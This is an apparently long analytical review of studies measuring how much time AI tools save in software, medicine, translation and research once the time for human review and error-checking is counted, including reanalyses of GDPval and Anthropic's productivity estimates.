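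Bug fixes might reveal some problems that reverts miss. After developers adopted AI, their bug-fix pull requests rose to 2.6 times the earlier number, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. The extra fixes could mean that AI-written code contained more faults, or that developers had more time to fix old ones. He and colleagues couldn't tell which, because they had no access to the company's list of reported bugs.

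The researchers checked what developers worked on next. Within a week of submitting an AI-written change, a developer was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same project than after other changes, but also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature. Developers who submitted AI-written changes seem to have been busier in general, without spending an unusual share of their time on repairs. The test can't show whether a fix concerned the same code, and it misses faults that another developer repaired or that took longer than two weeks to surface.

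The company's output grew most steeply in early 2026 and the records end in April, so much of the code that received little human review was only weeks or months old by then.

### Whether companies can cut human review

These results may mean that much human review was wasteful and that the company lost little by cutting it. Doubts about the value of review are older than AI coding tools. He and colleagues cite a 2015 paper by Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford titled *Code reviews do not find bugs*. In the experiment with eye-tracking glasses, participants fixed only 28 of 71 hidden defects in an agent's code. Skipping a review does no harm if the reviewer would have missed the defect anyway.

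The other reading is that the costs are real but haven't appeared yet. He and colleagues cite research linking AI coding tools to growing complexity, more rewriting of recent code and developers who understand their own programs less well. These problems build up slowly and wouldn't show up in a few months of data on reverts. Developers also learn how a program works by reviewing each other's changes, so a team that stops reviewing may have trouble when something breaks and nobody knows the code. But He and colleagues also cite a controlled experiment in which developers had no more difficulty extending code that others had written with AI than code written without it.

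The company's own figures are some evidence against the idea that it cut only empty reviews. If it had, silent approvals should have fallen most, but their share stayed at about half, and nearly all of the decline was in reviews with comments. Automated review may explain this without any loss of quality, because human reviewers would have had less to add if the software had already pointed out the obvious problems. Review software wrote about half of all comments at the company. But reviewers with too much to do would also have commented on a smaller share of changes, so the decline fits both explanations.

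Evidence of how many defects automated reviewers catch, and which ones they miss, would help most. He and colleagues note that researchers are only beginning to test this. Their data show that a company can replace part of its human review with automated review for most of a year without more frequent reverts. They don't show that the automated reviews prevented anything, because reverts might have stayed as rare if the company had dropped some of its human review without replacing it.

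Even without that evidence, a company can calculate when review saves time. Suppose a human review takes 15 minutes, and without it 2 more changes in every 100 contain a serious defect. Review then saves time if such a defect takes more than 15/0.02 = 750 minutes, or 12.5 hours, to fix on average. A defect in an internal tool may well take less time than that, but one that exposes customers' data would take far more. If skipping review let through only 1 more defect per 1,000 changes, the break-even point would be 250 hours.

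A company could measure how many defects human review prevents by randomly assigning low-risk changes to automated review alone or to both automated and human review, then auditing both groups later. If 2% of changes in one group and 1% in the other contained a serious defect, the company would need about 2,300 changes in each group to detect the difference reliably. The company that He and colleagues studied averaged about 7,000 pull requests a month, so it could collect enough changes within weeks, though some defects might take a year or more to discover.

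## Measured effects in medicine, translation and research

The software company's logs recorded which changes people approved, but not how long they spent reading them. Hospital record systems store the time of each click, so researchers can separate reading from writing. Translators and people who compile research reviews have also timed their work, and a few studies have counted the errors left in the finished work.

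### Drafted replies to patients

Many hospitals let patients send messages to their doctors, and some now have an AI draft the replies. The doctor sees the draft with the patient's message and either edits it or starts with a blank reply.

*AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) reports an early controlled test at UC San Diego in 2023, which compared 52 physicians who received AI-drafted replies to patient messages with 70 who did not. Physicians with drafts spent 21.8% longer reading before they began a reply, and their replies were 17.9% longer. Their writing time fell by 5.9%, which could be due to chance. For a physician who used to read for 26 seconds and write for 70, that means about 6 more seconds of reading and 4 fewer of writing. In a Stanford pilot the same year, described in HealthDay's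 *AI-Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages Are Feasible, Usable* (2024), clinicians used 20% of the drafts, and neither reading nor writing time changed.

Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, followed 100 clinicians at a Dutch hospital who answered 919 messages in 2024, with drafts by GPT-4. The table gives medians, so the first two times don't add up to the third.

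| How the clinician replied | Replies | Time before writing | Writing time | Total time | Words sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank reply | 390 | 34 s | 88 s | 157 s | 34 |
| Started with the draft but kept almost none of it | 302 | 54 s | 100 s | 171 s | 37 |
| Started with the draft and kept more of it | 227 | 53 s | 74 s | 153 s | 54 |

Clinicians who kept more of the draft spent 14 seconds less writing than those who started from a blank reply, but 19 seconds more reading. For a third of all replies, the clinician started with a draft and discarded most of it, and these replies took the longest.

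Drafts might save time if they didn't also make replies longer. The 53 shortest replies based on a draft had a median of 35 words, about the same as replies written from scratch, and took 117 seconds, compared with 157 for those written from scratch. But clinicians chose when to use a draft and may have done so for the easier messages. Clinicians who wrote from scratch were also shown a draft, so their times don't truly measure unaided work.

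Drafts that nobody uses still take time to read. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) covers 75 clinicians and support staff at a New York health system, who used 19.4% of drafts. According to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*, the median response took 331 seconds with a draft and 355 without. The software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that staff never answered. If the 19.4% refers to messages that staff answered, they would answer 20 of every 100 messages and use a draft for about 4, saving 24 seconds on each, or 96 seconds in all. Spending one second on each of the 96 unused drafts would cancel that saving.

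Reviews of later work are no more encouraging. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies from 2023 to 2025 and reports inconsistent time savings, although many clinicians felt less burdened. C4TBH's *AI drafts for patient portal replies may increase primary care clinician editing* reports a 2026 analysis of more than 146,000 conversations, which concluded that drafts can add editing work. Many of the live systems used GPT-4, and current models probably need fewer corrections, but doctors would still have to read the drafts.

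The San Diego, Dutch and New York researchers didn't count errors in the replies that patients received. In one San Diego example, the draft suggested an X-ray for a sore elbow, and the physician kept only the first sentence. Other physicians may let such advice through, as those in the experiment described earlier did with most of the planted errors.

### Notes on patient visits

An AI scribe records a doctor's conversation with a patient and drafts the note for the patient's file. The doctor then reads, corrects and signs it. Because the doctor took part in the conversation, they can check most of the draft from memory.

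In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), researchers at UCLA randomly assigned 238 physicians to one of two AI scribes, Nabla or Microsoft's DAX, or to their usual way of working. According to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*, the average time per note fell over two months by 41 seconds for physicians with Nabla, from 4 minutes 30 seconds, and by 18 seconds for those without AI, a net saving of about 23 seconds. DAX made no clear difference.

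Physicians used Nabla in only 29.5% of visits, so the average understates how much time it saved when they used it. If the whole saving came from those visits, it was about 78 seconds per note. Using Nabla for every visit might not save that much per note, since physicians may have picked the visits that suited it.

A trial at the University of Wisconsin found a larger effect, perhaps because its 66 clinicians had volunteered to use the scribe and did so for a median of 71% of their notes. The trial randomly assigned each clinician to start in week 1, 7 or 13. Rethinking Clinical Trials' *Grand Rounds January 30, 2026* (2026) gives average savings of 21 minutes on notes and 30 minutes of work outside working hours, apparently per eight-hour day. But Afshar and Baumann (2026), in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, show that a few extreme values produced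 much of the saving outside working hours. Without the top 3% of observations, that saving drops to 11 minutes, with an interval that reaches zero. The saving on notes stays at about 20 minutes without the top 0.5%.

Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* reports that more than 1,800 clinicians who adopted an AI scribe at five American hospital systems spent 16 minutes less per day on documentation than the trend among 6,770 colleagues would predict. Their total time in the record system fell by only 13 minutes, so they may have spent slightly more time on its other functions. Time in the system outside working hours didn't clearly change. Clinicians who used the scribe in more than half of their visits saved three times as much documentation time, but only 32% of adopters used it that often. Clinicians chose whether to adopt a scribe,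 so this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial.

Some of the documentation work may move to after the shift. In *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, clinicians who used a scribe spent 73 seconds less per patient on documentation during the shift, but 9 seconds more after it ended. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes a study of 99 clinicians who saved about 46 seconds per patient, while their after-hours time in the record system rose significantly.

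Clinicians' estimates of the time they save can be much higher than the savings recorded in logs. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* reports that frequent users spent 13.6 fewer minutes a day writing notes, according to the logs, or 68 minutes over a five-day week. Most clinicians in the survey, which also included people who seldom used the scribe, reported saving hours a week outside clinic time.

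### Editing the notes

Few trials measure the time spent correcting a drafted note separately from the rest of the work. *For the record*, a review of the research, cites a simulation in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. Physicians in the UCLA trial's Nabla group had spent that long on a whole note before the trial, though simulated visits may produce longer notes. In *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, also a simulation, scribes cut documentation time by 69.1% but did not significantly shorten the visits as a whole.

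Editors of AI output seem to spend more effort adding what is missing than correcting what is wrong. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, doctors added 18,140 words to 248 drafts and deleted 2,274, or about eight added for each one deleted. Officials who checked how AI had sorted consultation responses also added more than they removed. A doctor who remembers the visit can fill in a missing symptom, but a reviewer who wasn't there would have to play the recording.

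As a rough estimate from those figures, typing all the final notes by hand at 52 words a minute would take 17.4 hours. With the scribe, the doctors would wait 0.7 hours for the drafts, read for 3.1 hours and type additions for 5.8 hours. The total of 9.6 hours is 45% less than typing everything, and most of it would be spent adding to the drafts. The estimate uses typical typing and reading speeds, not logged times, and leaves out time spent thinking.

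Clinicians' changes to AI-drafted notes are rarely cosmetic. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* examined notes from 200 visits. Edits to orders for tests and procedures were the most common, at 40.0%, followed by symptoms at 30.3% and prescriptions at 27.3%. Edits to language style were at only 7.2%. According to *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, doctors edited the assessment and treatment plan section most heavily. Much of the reasoning in that section may never have been spoken during the visit, so even a perfect transcript wouldn't contain it.

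### Errors in signed notes

The UCLA physicians said that the drafts "occasionally" contained clinically significant inaccuracies, most often omissions or wrong pronouns. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), physicians rated 356 drafts for errors. More than 80% had no significant error, but a small number could have caused serious harm if uncorrected. EMJ's *Doctors Make Better Clinical Notes than AI Scribes* describes a 2026 comparison in which AI-written notes scored lower than clinicians' notes in all ten areas assessed, including thoroughness.

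These results describe the AI's drafts, not the signed notes. The best evidence that review removes many errors comes from older research, cited in *For the record*, on notes made with speech-recognition software. Human review reduced clinically significant errors in those notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. An AI scribe's omissions may be harder to spot than misheard words, which often make no sense in context.

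The Wisconsin researchers came closer to comparing finished work. Professional coders checked 6,110 notes to see whether the diagnosis in the note matched the one on the bill. Notes written with the scribe scored 6.87 out of 10, and the others scored 5.94. The score covers only one kind of error, and clinicians chose which visits to record.

Even a small rise in errors that physicians miss could cancel the time saved at UCLA. Saving 23 seconds per note adds up to 38 minutes per hundred notes. If one extra note in every hundred contains an error after signing, the scribe saves time only when that error takes less than 38 minutes to correct, and a wrong prescription could easily take longer.

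Hospitals buy AI scribes for reasons besides saving time. Burnout scores improved in both randomised trials, and Mass General Brigham's researchers doubt that saving 16 minutes a day can fully explain such improvements. Doctors may find it less tiring to correct a note than to write one, or to talk to a patient without typing. The AI may also save the time of human scribes, whose hours aren't included in doctors' logs. As the Wisconsin health system expanded its use of the AI, the number of clinicians with a remote human scribe fell from 250 to 35, which reduced costs by $4.4 million.

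### Slower decisions that were better

Doctors can also use AI to think through a case, which may take longer without wasting their time. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, Goh and colleagues (2025) gave 92 physicians written cases and asked how they would manage the patients. They randomly selected which physicians could use GPT-4 in addition to the usual reference sources.

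Physicians with GPT-4 took 119 seconds longer per case than physicians without it and scored 6.5 percentage points higher. At that rate, they spent about 31 extra minutes for each gain equal to full marks on one case (119 seconds divided by 0.065). The extra time is worthwhile if a badly managed case leads to another appointment, but not if the points came from details that wouldn't affect the patient.

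GPT-4 alone scored about as well as the physicians who used it. The physicians spent extra time without visibly improving on the AI's answers, though the experiment was too small to rule out a modest gain or loss. The cases were also written summaries, whereas a doctor with a real patient has to gather the facts first.

### Fewer second readings of mammograms

In Sweden and much of Europe, two radiologists independently read each mammogram taken in breast cancer screening. A Swedish trial tested whether AI could identify which scans needed the second reader. The software gave each scan a risk score and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the scans with lower scores, and two read those with the highest.

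The trial's interim results showed a 44% cut in the number of readings. Ordinary double reading of 100 scans takes 200 readings, and a 44% cut leaves 112, so roughly one scan in ten still had two readers. A radiologist looked at every scan, and the saving came from skipping most second readings. The trial counted readings rather than minutes, so the 44% would overstate the time saved if radiologists spent longer on scans when they were the only reader.

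*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) reports the full results for about 106,000 women. Radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, a difference that could be due to chance. Their number matters because a screening programme can raise its detection rate by finding tumours that would never have caused harm.

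Scans get a second reader because one person misses cancers, even though dropping all second readings would save more work than using AI did. The trial had no group with a single reader and no AI, so it can't separate the benefit of sending the riskiest scans to a second reader from the benefit of the AI's marks. It also doesn't support leaving the low-risk scans unread, since a person read all of them.

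### Correcting machine translation

Translators have corrected machine output for decades, a task they call post-editing. In *Repairing Texts* (2001), the linguist Hans Krings distinguished three kinds of effort: the time spent, the edits made and the mental effort of deciding what to change. Researchers time the work and measure the edits with a program that logs keystrokes or compares the text before and after editing. They infer mental effort from pauses in typing and from how often and how long the translator's eyes rest on the words.

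A common measure of editing is:

edit rate = words inserted, deleted, replaced or moved / words in the corrected text

Suppose a 20-word sentence should say that a patient must not take a medicine, but the translation leaves out "not". The translator inserts one word, which takes about a second and gives an edit rate of 1/20, or 5%. But reading the original and the translation at four words a second takes ten seconds, even when the translation is perfect.

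Daems, Vandepitte and colleagues (2017) combined eye tracking with keystroke logging in *Identifying the machine translation error types with the greatest impact on post-editing effort*. They found that different kinds of error affected different measures of effort. Errors such as shifts in meaning and coherence problems were good indicators of effort, but some of these take few keystrokes to correct, so a count of edits can miss much of the work.

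Silvia Terribile's *Is post-editing really faster than human translation?* (2024) analysed 90 million words of commercial translation handled by 879 linguists. Post-editing machine translations was usually, but not always, faster than translating from scratch, and the amount of editing didn't correlate strongly with speed. *Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance* (Zouhar, Popel and colleagues, 2021) found a similar result with more than 30 professional translators. They made fewer changes when the system was better, but the time they needed was not straightforwardly related to its quality.

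Language models give a clearer gain. For *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024), Ali Merali had 300 professional translators do 1,800 tasks, either with one of 13 language models of different sizes or without AI. For every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the model, translators took 12.3% less time and graders rated their work 0.18 standard deviations higher. If that pattern continued, a hundredfold increase would cut the time by 23% (1 − 0.877²), though it could not fall below the time needed to read the source and the translation.

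In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) tested with 42 professional translators whether marking doubtful words let them read the rest more quickly. How well the marks worked depended on the subject, the language and the translator's speed. Marks based on human corrections differed only modestly from automatic ones, so a more accurate detector might not help much.

### Screening papers for a research review

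Before researchers summarise the evidence on a question, they search databases for possibly relevant papers. They read the titles and abstracts to choose which papers to read in full. A paper rejected at this stage is usually not considered again.

Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig (2026), in *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review*, compared how people and AI screened 1,131 records about the social meaning of gaze. The lead reviewer screened every record, and four trained assistants split the same set among themselves. The researchers also gave the records to several AI models, either in twelve files of up to 100 or all at once. They later confirmed 316 papers as eligible by reading the full texts.

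| Who screened | Human time | Eligible papers kept | Share of records kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead reviewer | 1,176 min | 262 | 42% |
| Four assistants | 1,628 min | 260 | 45% |
| GPT-5.4, twelve files | about 12–24 min | 261 | 44% |
| GPT-5.4, all at once | about 1–2 min | 211 | 35% |
| Lead reviewer and assistants | 2,804 min | 310 | 57% |
| Lead reviewer and GPT-5.4, twelve files | about 1,200 min | 307 | 57% |

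In the last two rows, a record was kept if either screener selected it. The human times come from logs, while the researchers estimated their time with the AI afterwards. None of the figures includes preparing the instructions.

When GPT-5.4 worked through the twelve files, no person read the abstracts, and the model missed about as many eligible papers as the lead reviewer did. Two runs with identical instructions gave different results, with 29 eligible papers kept in only one of them. Uploading everything at once saved perhaps 20 more minutes but missed 50 more papers, a saving of less than half a minute for each additional paper missed.

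Many research teams use two screeners because one misses too many papers. Replacing the assistants with GPT-5.4 saved about 1,600 minutes and lost three papers, so it saved effort overall only if each missed paper caused less than about nine hours of extra work on average. A team writing a broad overview might accept that, but a missed trial in a review of a drug's side effects could do far more damage.

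Screening also determines how much people have to read later. Given records in files of 100, Gemini 3.1 found 265 eligible papers, three more than the lead reviewer, but it kept 57% of the records compared with the reviewer's 42%, which left 164 more papers to read in full. If the researchers spent as little time operating Gemini as they did operating GPT-5.4, the extra reading would cancel the time saved on screening once each paper took more than about seven minutes to read.

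The number of eligible papers is uncertain. The lead reviewer alone judged the full texts, which could favour papers they had kept earlier. Nobody read the full texts of the 209 papers that the two human screenings and the first two AI runs had all rejected. A later AI run kept 13 of these, and the researchers thought two of the 13 should have been read in full.

### Collecting and extracting evidence

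Finding and writing up evidence takes much longer than reading a short summary of it, so AI can save more time. *Real-World Evaluation of an AI Agent Drafting Translational Impact Summaries* (Arvan, Osterholt and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that searches for signs that medical researchers' work has benefited the public, such as a new guideline or a cheaper treatment. The agent collected 507 findings about ten researchers at the University of Illinois Chicago and normally gave a source for each. Two staff members independently accepted, edited or rejected every finding.

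Each reviewer needed a median of 14 minutes per researcher, and both judged 81.7% of the findings usable. Staff had estimated that assembling such a record by hand takes 15 hours. Nobody timed the manual work, but even if it took only two hours, two reviewers at 14 minutes each would still save more than an hour and a half.

Reviewing a median of 44.5 findings in fourteen minutes leaves about 19 seconds for each, in which the reviewer was supposed to open the source, compare it with the finding and choose an action. This is plausible for a researcher's home page, but tight for a claim about falling treatment costs in a long paper. The reviewers disagreed about 62 findings. If only the more lenient one had checked them, 42 findings that the other rejected would have gone into the record. Many of these disputes were about how to count a grant or whether an activity had produced a benefit, so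 they aren't all errors.

The reviewers skipped the publication lists, which came straight from databases, and added no findings of their own, but the agent may still have missed some. In a separate test, it found 76% to 82% of the researchers' known online profiles. People searching without AI found 82% on one set of researchers, and people using a chatbot found 85% on another. Nobody measured how much evidence of public benefit the agent missed, so the 14 minutes may produce a less complete record than the 15 hours would.

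In *Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Data Extraction With a Large Language Model*, Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025) measured time and errors in data extraction, which means copying details such as doses, patient numbers and results from each study into a table. In six live research reviews, one team did this by hand, while another had versions of Claude fill in the table and a person check it. Blinded assessors then compared the two teams' results for 63 studies and 9,341 items.

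The AI-assisted team saved a median of 41 minutes per study. It got 9.0% of items wrong, compared with 11.0% for the manual team, and major error rates were almost equal at 2.5% and 2.7%. Missing items were the most common error for both teams. The 41 minutes is approximate because the researchers had trouble tracking time consistently, but since errors didn't rise, there is no time spent fixing extra errors to subtract from it.

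### Where time fell and where errors did

The table puts the main results side by side. "Not compared" means that nobody counted errors in finished work with and without AI.

| Study | Human work the AI replaced | Change in time | Change in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tai-Seale and colleagues | Typing short replies | More reading, no clear change in writing | Not compared |
| Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues | Typing short replies | No clear change | Not compared |
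| *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* | Writing visit notes | −9.5% with Nabla, no clear change with DAX | Not compared |
| Afshar and Baumann | Writing visit notes | About −20 min a day | Diagnoses matched bills better |
| Goh and colleagues | None, advice added to the task | +119 s per case | Scores up 6.5 points |
| Gommers and colleagues | Most second readings | −44% of readings (interim result) | More cancers found, no more false alarms |
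| Merali | First draft of a translation | −12.3% per tenfold training compute | Higher grades |
| Figalová and colleagues | The second screening | About −1,600 min | 3 more papers missed out of 316 |
| Arvan and colleagues | Searching and writing | 14 min per reviewer, against an estimated 15 hours | Not compared |
| Gartlehner and colleagues | First extraction of data | −41 min per study | 9.0% wrong instead of 11.0% |

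The clearest difference between the cases that saved time and those that lost it is how long the replaced work takes compared with reading the AI's version. A Dutch clinician typed a reply from scratch in 88 seconds, so 19 extra seconds of reading used up over a fifth of the time a draft could have saved. When the replaced work takes 15 hours, 14 minutes of review uses up less than 2%. For patient messages, a more fluent model changes this ratio very little, but choosing which messages get a draft and keeping the drafts short could change it a lot.

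AI can also save effort where two people would otherwise do the same work. In mammography and in screening research papers, one person still read everything while the AI took over part or all of the second person's reading. The saving didn't depend on the remaining reader working faster. The 44% saving from mammography doesn't apply to an office where only one person reads each document, because there is no second reading to replace.

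Errors are harder to compare because reviewers checked the output against different things. Doctors had their memory of the visit, and data extractors had the paper. The staff in Chicago had a link to a source for most findings, but no list of what the agent should have found. Their apparent time saving is the largest in the table, but it comes with some of the least evidence about what was missing.

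## How published claims of time saved treat checking

Many of the best-known claims about time saved don't come from timing people at work. They range from AI being 100 times as fast as an expert to AI saving almost nothing, largely because they differ in whose time they include. The table illustrates this with invented times for the one-page brief that takes an analyst 90 minutes by hand.

| Time included | Minutes with AI | Speedup |
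|---|---|---|
| The model's running time | 1 | 90 times |
| The user's time until the draft looks finished | 6 | 15 times |
| The whole task, with checking and repair | 34 | 2.6 times |
| The whole task, plus colleagues' extra time afterwards | 45 | 2 times |

### OpenAI's 100-fold speedup

GDPval is OpenAI's test of how well AI models do professional work, such as preparing a spreadsheet or a legal document, across 44 occupations. Experts in each occupation compared a model's work with another expert's without being told which was which. Lijo quotes OpenAI's 2025 announcement that leading models could do the tasks "roughly 100x faster and 100x cheaper than industry experts". The claim compares the expert's working time with the model's running time and leaves out review.

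*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) also estimates the speedup with review included. An expert takes 404 minutes per task on average (H), and reviewing a model's output takes 109 minutes (R). GPT-5 is 90 times as fast as the expert, so it needs about 4.5 minutes (M). Graders preferred its work to the expert's in 39% of comparisons (w).

Suppose an expert asks GPT-5 for one draft, reviews it, and does the whole task by hand if the draft isn't good enough. The average time is then:

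M + R + (1 − w) × H = 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

Dividing 404 by 360 gives a speedup of 1.12, or 44 minutes saved per task. If the expert instead keeps asking for new drafts until one is good enough, they need 1/w drafts on average, or about 2.6:

(M + R) / w = 113.5 / 0.39 ≈ 291 minutes

That is a speedup of 1.39. The cost advantage shrinks in the same way, from 474 times cheaper to between 1.18 and 1.63 times.

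| Model | Drafts preferred to the expert's | Speedup, running time only | Speedup, one try | Speedup, repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 |

GPT-4o has the shortest running time of the four models, but it is the only one that would slow the expert down. Asking for a draft saves time only if the share of drafts the expert accepts, multiplied by the time the expert would need to do the task alone, is greater than the time it takes to generate and review a draft. The expert therefore has to accept at least 28% of drafts to recover the time spent reviewing all of them.

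### What drives the estimate

The 1.12 speedup depends heavily on the assumption that the expert starts again from nothing after rejecting a draft. Lijo drops that assumption and calculates a range of possible speedups, from 1.12 if every rejected draft needs a full redo to 3.56 (404/113.5) if repairs take no time and only generation and review remain.

OpenAI's own data suggest that the true figure is somewhere in between. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts rate the GPT-5 drafts that had lost to the human version. These experts judged about 29% unfit, including roughly 3% that would have been catastrophic, for example because of a wrong diagnosis. They rated another 23% better than the human version after all, and most of the rest acceptable but weaker. If an expert redid only the unfit drafts, at most 18% of all drafts (0.61 × 0.29), the average time would be about 185 minutes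 and the speedup 2.2. The expert would have to accept work that is sometimes weaker than their own.

GPT-5 is now an old model, and reviewers should accept more drafts from newer ones. At an acceptance rate of 80%, the one-try speedup would be 2.1, and at 95% it would be 3.0. Review time would still limit the speedup to 3.7, even if the model were perfect and answered instantly.

That limit is only as reliable as the two times used to calculate it. The 109 minutes is how long graders took when they first judged a task, which involved ranking two or more pieces of work and explaining the ranking. An expert who already knows the task and has a single draft to approve might be quicker. If review took half as long, GPT-5's one-try speedup would rise to 1.32 and the limit to about 7. But an expert who had to put their name to the result might take longer.

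The 404-minute average comes from experts' own reports of how long the tasks take, which other experts then checked. OpenAI gives a median of 5 hours for the public tasks, but a later set of records for the same tasks has a median of 2.34 hours. If the average were also half as long and review still took 109 minutes, using GPT-5 with one try would be 0.85 times as fast as working by hand.

Patwardhan and colleagues also left out the time it might take to review the expert's own work. If that took 109 minutes too, the one-try speedup would rise to 1.20. Other omissions favour the AI. The formula doesn't include time for writing instructions, because each task came with a full description. When the researchers cut the descriptions to 42% of their length on average, GPT-5 did worse, partly because it struggled to work out the missing context. An expert who spent 30 minutes writing down context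 they already knew would lose most of the 44 minutes saved.

The formula also assumes that reviewers never miss anything, and Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that it does not account for catastrophic mistakes. If the one-try workflow let through one extra serious error per hundred tasks, it would save time only when each error took less than about 73 hours to undo (44 minutes saved per task divided by 0.01).

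### A later test that timed the review

*Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026), a newer study of the same 220 tasks, recorded how long experts took with AI, including the time they spent giving instructions, waiting, reviewing and correcting. It reports that experts using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 took about 23% less time than experts working without AI. This speedup of 1.3 is within the range that OpenAI had estimated for GPT-5.

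The figure's 95% interval runs from 46% less time to 5% more, and different people did the tasks with and without AI, so differences in skill or speed could account for part of the gap. The calculation also covers only the tasks on which another model, GLM 5.2, matched the AI-assisted expert's work without human help. GLM 5.2 matched the unaided experts about twice as often as it matched the AI-assisted ones, and on those tasks the published figures imply that AI-assisted experts saved around 40% of their time. The saving across all 220 tasks could differ from both numbers.

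The AI-assisted work also seems to have been better, since GLM 5.2 matched it less often. But an AI judge made the comparisons, and it agreed with human experts on only 23 of the 32 they also reviewed. Nobody counted the errors left in the finished work.

The study's more prominent figure is that GLM 5.2 saves 1.64 hours (98 minutes) of expert time per task. Zeinali and colleagues subtracted the model's running time from the unaided expert's time whenever the judge rated the model's work at least as good as the expert's, and counted no saving otherwise. They did not include time for human review. In an office, someone would have to review every output to know which ones to keep. At OpenAI's figure of 109 minutes per output, the review would take longer than the 98 minutes saved.

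### Estimates from usage logs

AI companies can also use records of users' activity to estimate how much time their products save. In November 2025, Anthropic had Claude read 100,000 conversations from its chat service and estimate how long each task would take a professional without AI and how long it had taken with AI. Claude estimated that the tasks would take about 90 minutes on average without AI, and that AI cut the time by about 80%. In one extreme case, it estimated that teachers developed course material in 11 minutes that would otherwise have taken 4.5 hours.

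Anthropic states that these figures don't include time people spend checking or polishing the output after the conversation. An 80% saving on a 90-minute task leaves 18 minutes of work. If the user then spends 30 minutes checking the answer and putting it into a finished document, the saving falls to 47%, and 72 minutes of such work would eliminate it. Anthropic notes that randomised trials have usually found smaller savings, from 56% down to less than zero, perhaps because its own figures omit this later work or because the trials tested older models.

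Claude can only roughly estimate how long work takes. Anthropic tested it on 1,000 software tasks for which developers had logged their hours. Claude's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the logged times, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own forecasts, although Claude saw only each task's title and description. It tended to overestimate short tasks and underestimate long ones. Its estimates are useful for comparing tasks, but the test did not measure how long people spend checking Claude's answers.

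Anthropic used the estimates to calculate that AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US productivity growth over ten years, if everyone adopted it. In January 2026, Anthropic responded to the objection that workers have to check AI output. It multiplied the time saved on each kind of task by how often Claude succeeded at it. This lowered the gain to 1.2 points based on use of the chat service, and to 1.0 based on use by businesses that connect their own software to Claude.

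This adjustment accounts for failed tasks but not for the effort of finding out which ones failed. Suppose a task takes 60 minutes by hand and 10 with Claude, which succeeds two times out of three. Anthropic's method gives an average saving of 33 minutes (two thirds of 50). But if the user has to spend 15 minutes checking each answer and redo the failures by hand, which adds an average of 20 minutes (a third of 60), the average time is 10 + 15 + 20 = 45 minutes, and the saving is 15.

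Checking time matters more as the apparent speedup grows. Anthropic estimates a speedup of about 12-fold for chat tasks that require a college education to understand. At that rate, an hour's work takes 5 minutes, and a 15-minute check would reduce the speedup to threefold.

Other researchers estimate time savings without observing any users. In *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026) had a language model simulate a worker who uses a chatbot. For each task, the simulation lists the steps, how long each normally takes and how much time AI could save on it. They conclude that AI could save substantial time on at least half of the tasks in 47% of US occupations. Listing the steps makes the estimates easier to criticise than a single percentage, but any time included for checking is only the model's estimate. Wan and colleagues present the results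 as potential savings, which may not raise productivity.

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, the AI agents that Anthropic's employees supervised were working six hours for every employee hour. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Staff wrote more code, closed more sales and processed more contracts per person as they adopted AI, so they evidently didn't need to read it all to get more done. Instead of reading everything, employees have started building tools that show what the agents are doing. Higher output alone doesn't show how many errors got through.

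### Surveys of hours saved and lost

Several software companies have asked employees how much of the time AI saves them goes on checking and corrections. In Pavese's *Stop Chasing AI Speed*, Workday, which sells software for managing staff, estimates that about 37% of the time saved is lost to rework. For an employee who uses AI heavily, that loss comes to about a week and a half per year. Assuming a 40-hour week and 48 working weeks a year, this is about 75 minutes a week, which implies that AI saved about 3.4 hours a week before rework.

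Workday's 37% figure covers time spent correcting, clarifying or rewriting poor output. It doesn't include time spent checking a report and finding nothing wrong, so the full figure for time spent on review could be higher.

Foxit, which sells document software, asked about checking itself. Accounting Today reports these weekly averages:

| Group | Time saved | Time spent validating AI output | Difference |
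|---|---|---|---|
| Executives | 4 h 36 min | 4 h 20 min | +16 min |
| Other users | 3 h 36 min | 3 h 50 min | −14 min |

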